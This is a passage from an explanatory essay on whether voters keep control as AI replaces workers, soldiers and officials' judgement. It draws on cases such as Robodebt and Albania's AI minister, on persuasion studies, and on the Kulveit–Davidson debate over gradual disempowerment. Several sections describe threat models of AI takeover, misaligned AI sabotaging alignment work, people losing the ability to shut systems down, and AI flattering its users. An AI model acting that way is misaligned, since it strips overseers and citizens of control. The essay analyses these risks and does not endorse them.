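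Part of the explanation is that pensioners vote in the same elections as workers. A government that ignored an election because it disliked how pensioners voted would also be ignoring the votes of nurses, engineers, soldiers and tax officials, whose cooperation it needs. Workers also have reasons to defend pensions, since they have parents and expect to grow old. Retired people's political strength may therefore depend partly on people who still work, and they would lose that part of it if nobody's work were necessary.

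Kuwait is a rough guide to what happens when people who can't vote do most of the productive work. Oil provides about nine-tenths of the government's revenue. Citizens make up around a third of the population and mostly work for the state, while foreigners do most of the work in private companies. Citizens still elected a parliament that could block laws and force out ministers, and in 2011 protests and pressure from its members brought down a prime minister. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended it for up to four years, and no mass protest followed. The emir had always chosen the government, so Kuwait was never a full democracy. Its citizens did have real influence for decades without being economically necessary, but they could not stop the emir from taking it away.

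### How much work has AI replaced?

So far, AI seems to have made little difference to how much governments depend on their citizens. Irwin and colleagues cite 2025 research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that unemployment rose by 16 per cent in early-career jobs exposed to AI but stayed level among experienced workers. They add that it is not yet clear whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

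Governments still get most of their money from people. According to the Congressional Budget Office, individual income and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in fiscal year 2025, while corporate taxes brought in less than a tenth. Some of that income tax falls on investments, including shares in AI companies, so the part that depends on work is somewhat smaller. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average state's revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine. The paper suggests watching for when these proportions start to resemble an oil state's.

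Irwin and colleagues use a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show how far revenue from taxes on labour could fall. The most these taxes can raise, as a share of national income, is s / (1 + εs), where s is workers' share of national income and ε measures how strongly people cut back on taxable work when taxes rise. Workers in the United States have long received about 60 per cent of national income. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 46 per cent. If workers' share fell to 10 per cent, the limit would be 0.1 / 1.05, or about 9.5 per cent, and the government would need other sources of revenue.

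Workers have lost bargaining power to machines before and later regained it. Between about 1790 and 1830, British output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated, which economic historians call Engels' pause. But factories still needed workers, and wages and voting rights eventually improved. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, which AI might also take over. Employment figures can't yet settle whether they are right, and the early evidence suggests only that the change they describe has barely begun.

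### Soldiers who cannot refuse

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev. They had the weapons they needed, but not enough people willing to use them. The officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within a day.

Rulers have always needed such people, though how many has varied with technology. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine describe how effective but scarce bronze weapons gave power to a small elite who fought from chariots. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, so massed infantry replaced the charioteers and economic inequality fell. Railways later increased the number of soldiers a state could use, and missiles reduced it. Autonomous weapons could reduce it much further, and would also remove the chance that a soldier refuses to fire.

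Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments stop protests before they start. If surveillance systems can predict a protest and police can arrest its organisers beforehand, people never learn how many others would have joined. That would weaken citizens even in a country that still needed their work, because a general strike also needs organisers. Governments may adopt such systems without planning to use them against their own people, since a state without them could fall behind its rivals.

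A government would have to automate only part of its army. Hadshar points out that a single battalion has sometimes taken over a country because everyone else believed it had already won. Qureshi objected that armies buy new technology slowly, but Hadshar found this worrying too, because an army that delays for years and then rushes may not check its systems properly. Drones still need many people to build, launch and repair them, and no government in 2026 could put down a general strike without thousands of willing officers. If automation continues, a government could need the agreement of only a few commanders and engineers. Much would then depend on whether the machines were designed to reject unlawful orders.

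### How much less would a government concede?

An example with invented numbers shows what a loss of dependence would change. A government collects 100 units of revenue a year, and a majority of voters want three things from it. Higher pensions would cost 30, leaving a foreign war 20, and opening government contracts to independent auditors 4. If citizens responded to a refusal by striking and withholding taxes, the government would lose 60. Granting all three demands would cost only 54, so the government grants them.

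Later, most revenue comes from AI companies, and the government would lose only 6 from the same strike. It agrees to the audit and refuses the rest. The voters are as numerous and united as before, and officials count their votes just as honestly. If the government thinks there is only an even chance that people would carry out the strike, its expected loss falls to 3, and it refuses the audit too. Under the old economy, the same doubt would have lowered its expected loss from 60 to 30, still enough to win voters the higher pensions.

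Automated police could have a similar effect even if the government still needed people's work. Suppose the government could break the strike at a cost of 5. If that restored all its revenue, it would make no concession costing more than 5. But Levi's argument suggests that force is a poor way to collect revenue, and frightened people may do poor work. If breaking the strike restored only half of the lost 60, the government would still be 35 worse off, and would concede up to that amount. Citizens therefore lose the most bargaining power when AI replaces both their work and the officers who might refuse to act against them.

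These calculations leave out the value of office. If the governing party values another term at 40 and will lose the election unless it ends the war, it will end the war even though it would lose only 6 from a strike. Votes therefore have some force of their own, as long as a party that loses an election has to leave office. That condition can fail, as in the case of the president who weighed leaving against fighting, because automated forces could reduce the losses from fighting and make it more likely to succeed. But losing parties could still leave after the economic pressure to do so had weakened, if their leaders thought it wrong to stay and officials and judges would not help them. Drago and Laine themselves say that incentives influence what a society does but don't determine it.

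The dependence argument supports the conclusion that a government with less need for its citizens would lose less by ignoring them, and would probably ignore them more often over time. It does not follow that voters must lose control, or that they would lose it quickly in a country with strong institutions. The effect should be greatest on matters settled by people whom voters can't remove. In the invented republic, the lenders and generals would keep their positions whoever won, so they never faced the threat of losing office. They still had reason to fear the damage that millions of uncooperative citizens could do to the economy and the army, but AI could remove most of that threat without changing the elections.

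## If officials and voters rely on AI for advice, who decides?

A minister could keep her office and her majority but lose control of what her government does if she signs whatever an AI system prepares and can no longer tell when to refuse. Her voters could lose control in the same way by following AI advice on how to vote, even if no general or lender overrules anyone.

Officials can accept advice without losing control. In Ingham's example, an autocrat leaves monetary policy to his central banker but still controls it, because the banker would obey him if he formed a view. Similarly, a minister who accepts 99 of every 100 AI recommendations may still be in charge, provided that she would recognise a bad one and could get something else done instead. How often officials agree with AI therefore reveals little about their control, which depends more on whether they could have decided otherwise,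 in practice as well as in law.

### One law from problem to enforcement

Suppose a government wants to help people who can't afford to heat their homes. It asks the public for ideas, and an AI system sorts the 40,000 replies and proposes a cash payment, a price cap or loans for insulation. The minister can choose any of them. But thousands of tenants may have written that their landlords won't repair the boiler. If the system files those replies under "other", she never considers requiring landlords to make repairs. For her to learn of that option, somebody would have to read a good sample of the replies.

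In 2025 the Scottish Government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 replies about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The UK government, which built the tool, reported that it identified nearly the same themes as officials did. Officials can make this comparison only while they still do some of the work themselves.

Somebody then has to write the bill, and small choices of wording determine who gets help. If the draft defines a household as everyone who shares an electricity meter, ten tenants in a subdivided house share one payment. Members of parliament can amend the definition only if they notice what it does. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The councillors lost little control, because the law was short and they could see what it did. Long technical rules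 are harder to check. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft federal regulations.

A tenant who is refused the payment may go to court, where a judge has to interpret "household". In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether "landscaping" could include installing an in-ground trampoline. He treated the answer as one piece of evidence about ordinary usage and described his use of ChatGPT in his written opinion, so he could clearly have decided otherwise. Two other federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings with serious errors in 2025. Both later told the Senate that their staff had used AI on the drafts and that the drafts had gone out without the usual checks. The judges had full power to reject those drafts, but lawyers in the cases, not the judges, found the mistakes.

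AI could also change how courts decide even if it made no obvious errors. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges had done roughly the reverse. Some people would prefer the model's approach, but if judges came to rely on it, the law would change in practice without any legislature voting for the change.

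### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

In the last step, an agency decides individual claims and recovers money from people it thinks it has overpaid. Two governments automated part of this work before current AI systems existed.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that much income every fortnight she was on benefits. Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, but under Robodebt she had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

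Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 400,000 people. Its own lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging was probably unlawful, and from 2017 members of an appeals tribunal rejected debts based on it. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and it conceded the point only in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. Ministers and senior officials kept control of Robodebt throughout and could have stopped it at any time. Automation let them pursue far more people than their staff could have investigated, and left those people to find the errors.

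From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for officials to review. The model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a risk factor. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no explanation of why the model had selected a claim. They could legally overrule the model, but it is hard to judge whether a claim was wrongly selected without knowing why it was selected.

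The authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded back a family's entire benefit over a small mistake. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A better model would not have prevented all of the harm, because the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule that the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

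Governments often try to prevent such failures by requiring a person to make or approve the final decision. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in 2022 and argued that they give false reassurance, because people are generally poor at the oversight the policies require.

The experimental evidence is more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to decide about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

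A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special trust in the algorithm, but it did not find the selective pattern. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, reviewers can improve, though it is unclear how long a scandal's effect lasts.

Those participants saw brief predictions, whereas current models can produce a fluent argument for almost any recommendation. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers introduced errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice was all correct. Some of this gap may reflect the benefit of good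 advice rather than the harm of bad advice, since the trial had no group working without AI. But the doctors given wrong advice evidently missed some of the errors, despite their training.

A human reviewer also adds less as the AI system improves. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. An agency with a very accurate system could therefore improve its average results by telling staff to stop overruling it. But it would also lose the officials who could notice the system applying a policy that the elected government did not want.

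Workload can have the same effect without any such order. Suppose an official needs 30 minutes to check a claim properly, so she can check 16 in an eight-hour day. Her agency then introduces AI, dismisses most of her colleagues and sends her 200 AI-prepared decisions a day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. She still has the authority to reject any of them, but she can properly check only 16, so the AI in effect decides the rest.

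### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone furthest in giving AI a formal title. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. Prime Minister Edi Rama then made it a "minister" in the cabinet that parliament approved in September 2025 and gave it the job of removing corruption from public contracts. It has no staff or budget of its own, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), and the government has never named a person who is legally responsible for its decisions.

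So far there may be few decisions to answer for. ABC Color cites a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigation which found that Diella's part in awarding contracts was still unclear a year after the appointment. The head of the public procurement agency told the network's journalists that the project was "still in development" and that the technical specifications were only just ready. An Albanian digital expert called Diella an ordinary electronic service with a human face and name.

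Anila Bisha, an actress who says the government used her face and voice for Diella, Albania's AI minister, without her consent, asked a Tirana court to suspend Diella. The judge refused, but her case continues, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who must answer for Diella's decisions.

Rama has praised Diella as incorruptible, but people at AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, build and run it. Prosecutors have charged the agency's director in an investigation into rigged contracts. Nobody has found signs that anyone used Diella to rig them. If Diella ever chose the winners of public contracts, whoever set its criteria could favour a company without meeting a bidder or taking part in an individual award. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama has announced a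 second system for procurement and promised that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. That would be a real safeguard if losing bidders could see the criteria as well as the paperwork.

### Can AI change what voters want?

In Ingham's view, the people rule only if nobody else controls what they want. He doubted that political parties could control that, but conversational AI might be more persuasive than a party.

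*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to 1,000 pounds. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

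The AI systems' advantage came largely from volume. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. How much people thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

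Most of the effect faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. A single conversation is therefore a poor way to change someone's politics permanently, but it could matter just before a vote. Nobody yet knows what effect hundreds of conversations would have.

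The participants were also paid for their attention, and in a real campaign most people would hear from both sides. If both sides had equally good AI, their efforts might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI would still have an advantage, because they could choose which positions their systems argue for.

Voters also judge ideas by how many other people seem to hold them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, forecast that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember past exchanges, adapt to replies and pose as unconnected citizens. Their article, published in *Science* as a policy forum in 2026, warns that such a swarm could make a fringe view look like a consensus or drive critics out of public life with abuse. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* says that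 full-scale swarms "remain theoretical".

An earlier campaign gives some reason for doubt. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to try to influence Americans on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI would remove many of that operation's limits, but they expect some people to move to smaller groups or rely more on professional journalism.

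### What people already ask AI to decide

AI can influence people without anyone planning it, because they ask for its judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over actions that ought to express the user's values. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

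One example is someone who cares about a forest but is short of time, and asks AI to write his comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates his view, the authorities receive an opinion under his name that he doesn't hold. He still has his values and his right to comment, but his comment pushes the decision in a direction he didn't choose.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about society and culture, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users sent AI-written messages word for word and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

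These figures measure risk more than harm, because a single transcript seldom shows what a person really values or does next. Claude itself rated the conversations, though its ratings were usually close to human reviewers'. The study also covers mostly private matters, so it can't show how far people let AI form their political views. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone or losing a skill isn't always disempowering. For example, a driver who can't navigate by the stars loses nothing important if satellite navigation takes her where she wants to go.

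### When advice increases control

Officials relied on experts long before AI, and Weber thought this left elected politicians at a disadvantage. A good AI adviser could reduce that disadvantage. In the invented republic, a minister whose officials returned an unworkable draft law might have several workable ones by the afternoon, without hiring lawyers who had trained in the same ministry. A new party without experienced staff would gain even more, and so would a backbench member of parliament facing a 900-page bill.

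AI could also help voters. In the agency model, an official stays honest only if voters are likely enough to detect cheating, and AI could make detection much easier. Few citizens would read thousands of receipts themselves, but since 2016 a group of Brazilian volunteers has used a program called Rosie to search congress members' expense claims for suspicious payments, which the group then publicises for everyone.

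*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook that explores many such uses. In one chapter, Serge Sharoff points out that public debate favours people who know its vocabulary. AI could explain official language to everyone else and help them turn their experience into an argument, though Sharoff warns that it may also introduce bias or false information. Other contributors want to use AI to check facts and find contradictions during public discussions.

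Even persuasion can leave people better informed. In a study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), participants talked with an AI system that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Cheap AI persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigns compete with richer rivals.

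The case for automated administration is strongest where officials already abuse their discretion. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that standard procedures could weaken the patronage networks that steer Albanian contracts. It quotes the anti-corruption expert Andi Hoxhaj as saying that Diella is worth exploring if it could help address corruption. If voters' choice of government already makes no difference to who gets a contract, automating those decisions takes no control away from them.

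### What makes the difference?

All these benefits require an adviser that serves the person it advises. A minister's AI system might favour the company that made it, the ministry that configured it or the party that bought it, and a slight bias across thousands of recommendations would be hard to notice in any single one. Even a system designed to please its user may serve her badly. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment more favourably than usual. A company that trained its systems mainly on such ratings could end up selling systems that flatter users who think they are getting advice.

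Users can't easily detect this themselves, so being able to compare advisers matters. Suppose 101 voters have to judge whether a policy worked, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because individual errors mostly cancel out. Now suppose they all follow the same AI adviser, which is right 90 per cent of the time. Each voter is right more often than before, but the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time, because whenever the adviser is wrong, every voter is wrong. If the voters were divided about equally among three such advisers whose errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 97 per cent of the time.

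Real voters already share newspapers and party loyalties, so they have less independence to lose than the example assumes. Consulting several AI advisers helps less if they make the same mistakes. In 2025, Sweden's then prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked both ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat for a second opinion. The two companies have different interests, so using both makes it harder for either to mislead him. But the companies train their models on much of the same text, so agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks.

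Some officials also need to be able to work without AI advice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the system was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the hospitals might explain part of the drop, but it happened within months and among experienced specialists. A ministry that stopped writing its own laws might lose the skill as quickly. Its minister could still reject a draft, but if nobody on her staff could write another, she would have to ask the same system for a new one or give up the policy.

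## Would control pass to a few people or to no one?

When a ministry can no longer write a law without its AI system, the minister has lost some control, but who has gained any is unclear. The company that built the system or the officials who configured it may have. Kulveit and colleagues think that in the end nobody might gain control, because power over economies and states could pass to AI systems without any person or machine trying to seize it. Their critics mostly accept that ordinary people could lose control this way, but doubt that everyone could.

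### How everyone might lose

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with competition. A company that lets AI make its decisions can act faster and more cheaply than one that waits for its managers, so it takes the other company's customers. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Managers and ministers may not want to give up control, but if they refuse, they eventually lose out to competitors that let AI decide.

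Suppose two companies start at the same size. One has people check its AI's decisions and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other skips the checks and grows by 15 per cent. After 20 years the careful company has 29 per cent of their combined business, and after 50 years it has 10 per cent. If the checks instead used up one year's growth and the company then grew by 15 per cent a year, it would keep 47 per cent indefinitely. Competition is therefore much more dangerous if human control slows growth permanently than if it causes a single delay at the start.

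Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence the laws and customs that might protect human control, and weaker rules would then make them richer still. A state that depends on taxes from those companies has less reason to resist them. AI systems that produce most of the news and entertainment could also make it seem normal to hand more decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human control would be hard to stop because people would rely on the state, the economy and the culture to protect one another while all three were changing.

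David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that people living on state payments might become something like full-time activists for their own group's share. They could also face competition from simulated beings, because the resources that support one person might run millions of virtual minds that are more sympathetic. Keeping a "legacy human" alive might then come to look irresponsible.

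In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and treats this loss of control as the default outcome, even if developers make AI that does what its users want, unless something worse happens first. He also doubts that humans would survive for long after losing control.

### Davidson's reply

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disputes the paper's argument. He spent only a couple of days on these notes and calls them very rough, but they respond in turn to the paper's claims about the economy, culture and the state.

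Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages but points out that some would still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computing power, and the systems would then have little left to save. If AI systems still earned a lot, governments could tax more than half of that income and give the money to people. In the example of the two companies, the faster one's managers decide nothing, but its shareholders still receive the profits.

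His reply on culture depends on this. AI might produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still choose what to consume. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were doing well.

Davidson argues that fairly few people run the leading governments and AI companies. He says honest AI would warn them if they were about to lose power, which would give them good reason to compete less hard. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would end up without control. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent.

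Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what people want, or end with a few people holding extreme power. He can imagine all humans losing control even after developers have solved the technical alignment problem. But he guesses, without offering a calculation, that this is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If those had a 20 per cent chance, the chance of all humans losing control would be 2 per cent, which is still high for a permanent loss.

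He does take seriously a version in which AI is too well-behaved to seize power but keeps failing to serve people's interests, though he doubts this middle state would last. Millions of AI systems could spend years working on alignment, and he expects them either to solve it or to turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be a more familiar kind of AI takeover. He concedes that the middle state might last if alignment is harder than he expects.

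### Whom would the AI serve?

Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI does what humanity would want after ideal reflection, he agrees with Davidson. But if it does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, he thinks all humans could still lose control. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay asks whether people would lose control even if everyone had an AI that faithfully represented them. The commenter thinks not, but suspects that Kulveit's group would say yes.

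Kulveit also doubts that owning capital would protect people. Shares and savings have value only while a state enforces property rights, so people who lived on them would depend more on the state. Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state. Another commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

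This answer works well for most people, but less well for those who control the state. Davidson suggests that governments could give everyone capital and legally require them to invest it and live on the returns, so that they would not depend on a new payment each year. A later government could still change that law.

The commenter who replied for Kulveit added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson answered that such limits would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, without giving any of it to AI. English landowners similarly missed out on much of the new wealth created by the Industrial Revolution, although they had most of the wealth and political connections before it. But that new wealth went to other people, so the example is better evidence that wealth can change owners than that all humans can lose it.

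Kulveit's strongest point is that someone can hold formal office without having control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer sets the taxes or decides how to spend them. Kulveit thinks that presidents and chief executives, too, often serve their institutions more than they direct them. If a government's AI systems were loyal to the institution, its leaders might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems were loyal to one person, such as the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight this.

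Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. His first question is hard to answer if one person can rewrite the AI's instructions. But in a large government, those instructions would probably come from statutes, procurement rules and bargains between departments, and perhaps no single official would have the authority to change them.

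Another commenter objected that kings did not drift out of power. Charles I fought parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne after defying it. After further revolutions in America and France, British kings could see what might happen if they resisted, and they gave up the rest of their powers peacefully. The commenter thinks the equivalent would be AI systems taking some countries by force while others surrendered, which is much closer to a traditional takeover. The British example is also limited because the power that kings lost went to ministers and parliament, and there is no clear historical case in which power left human hands altogether.

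### Could the leaders agree to stop?

Davidson expects leaders to cooperate because they would face each other repeatedly. Suppose two leaders decide every year whether to restrain their use of AI or to race. Each gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a leader who races alone gets 5. If a leader values each year 0.9 times as much as the year before, permanent restraint by both is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 to her. If she races alone this year and both race every year after that, she gets 5 now and the later years are worth 9, for a total of 14, so she does better by restraining.

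The result changes if a single year of racing would give her an unbeatable lead. She would then race, because she would get 5 every year, worth 50 in total. This version is closer to the one in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), where each side wants the others to shut down their AI systems so that it can overtake them.

Leaders must also be able to check that their rivals are keeping an agreement. Trying to make the best case against his own view, Davidson imagines one country's AI needing to inspect the training data and code of another's, which the second country might refuse for fear of leaking its secrets. In the same scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop offering truthful AI on awkward subjects, and leaders come to believe that they are losing nothing of value. Davidson found this more convincing than he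 had expected but still unlikely. Company employees would have strong reasons to want truthful AI, for example, and he doubts that culture would change so much if the older generation no longer died off.

One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain. A ruler might choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let his AI do as it pleased with whatever he controlled. Other rulers would have to make similar bargains or fall behind. Davidson thought this still involved misaligned AI, since if the AI were aligned, the ruler could hand over to a system that represented his interests. The co-author replied that people may have to trade long-term control for short-term success even if they know how to build such a system. Someone else observed that today's leaders often choose bad advisers, so access to good ones may not be enough.

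Perhaps only a few leaders would have to agree. Chin and colleagues cite 2025 figures showing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses used through programming interfaces. This supports Davidson's view that coordination would be manageable, but the same concentration would make it easier for a few people to control everyone else.

### Would people have time to respond?

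A coup may be over before anyone can organise against it, but people could observe a gradual loss of control and learn from its early stages. For this reason, Davidson would leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't show permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

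Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, they treat society as a passive audience, although people who lose work or status usually organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may organise better than earlier generations did. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline in human control less likely.

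Resistance makes a smooth loss of control less plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that people will win. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and he expects people whose jobs depend on AI to defend it. If a government with automated police defeated the protesters, power would become concentrated. Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could keep up with the rest, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

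Some writers expect ordinary politics to deal with the problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses legal liability for AI agents, says that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This assumes that voting will still be effective, which is what the two sides disagree about.

GideonF describes several ways people could lose the chance to shut AI systems down, even if developers knew how to build systems that obeyed a shutdown command. Hospitals, food supplies and banks might depend on AI so heavily that nobody dared to switch it off. Companies that used the switch might lose to competitors that never did. Lawmakers might give AI systems a right not to be shut down, or owners might give up the switch because they believed their systems had feelings. These are sketches from a draft, and four of the original paper's authors mentored the project, so the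 sketches are not independent support for that paper. They do offer the explanation that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks for.

In a 2025 exchange below GideonF's post, David Manheim questioned how much control people have to lose. He thought that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy could not be sure of making a company turn off a data centre, because the law protects companies too, and that even a supermajority could not do it reliably, and certainly not quickly. He argued that companies already ignored laws and a few people already held much of the power, and that AI had little to do with either. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied that AI had begun to matter in the last couple of years, and that older information technology had long helped people turn money into influence. Krueger sees gradual disempowerment mainly as a continuation of past trends, but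 says Duvenaud expects a sharper change once people's work becomes unnecessary.

Manheim is right that majorities are often slow, but a supermajority in parliament can sometimes remove the legal obstacles within months, as Hungary's did in 2026 to dismiss the president. Such a parliament could probably pass a law to close a data centre just as quickly. But legislators might decide not to if the country's hospitals and power grid depended on it.

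### Why it matters who is left in control

The two sides agree on much of what could happen to ordinary people. Davidson accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work had no value, that competition could concentrate power without anyone plotting to seize it, and that ideas harmful to people could spread more easily once societies no longer needed productive humans. Both sides think misaligned AI would make all this worse. They disagree mainly about whether the people at the top would eventually lose control too.

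If a few people kept control, everyone else would face the old problems of getting a fair share of the wealth and restraining a tyrant, which those in power might prefer to leave unsolved. If everyone stood to lose control, even presidents and company heads would have a selfish reason to prevent it, and voters could find allies among them. But these leaders might not act in time if they expected to gain power for decades before losing it.

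Researchers don't know whether deliberate power grabs or gradual disempowerment deserves more attention, and Hadshar lists this among the things she wishes they understood better in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*. The answer matters because protecting against one danger can increase the other. If a government's AI obeys the president personally, the president can stop it from drifting out of human control but can also use it against everyone else. If it obeys only the institution's rules, the president can't easily turn it against opponents but may be unable to correct it when the rules produce something nobody wants. To avoid both dangers, a country would need officials who could redirect the AI and voters who could remove those officials.

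## What would keep votes binding?

A country could write into its constitution that officials must be able to redirect the government's AI and that voters must be able to remove those officials. Madison would have called this a parchment barrier. Such a rule holds only if breaking it would hurt someone with the power to respond. After 1689, English kings respected Parliament's control of the army largely because Parliament also controlled the taxes that paid the soldiers. Any proposal for keeping votes binding as AI spreads needs backing from people with similar leverage.

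### Keeping citizens' leverage

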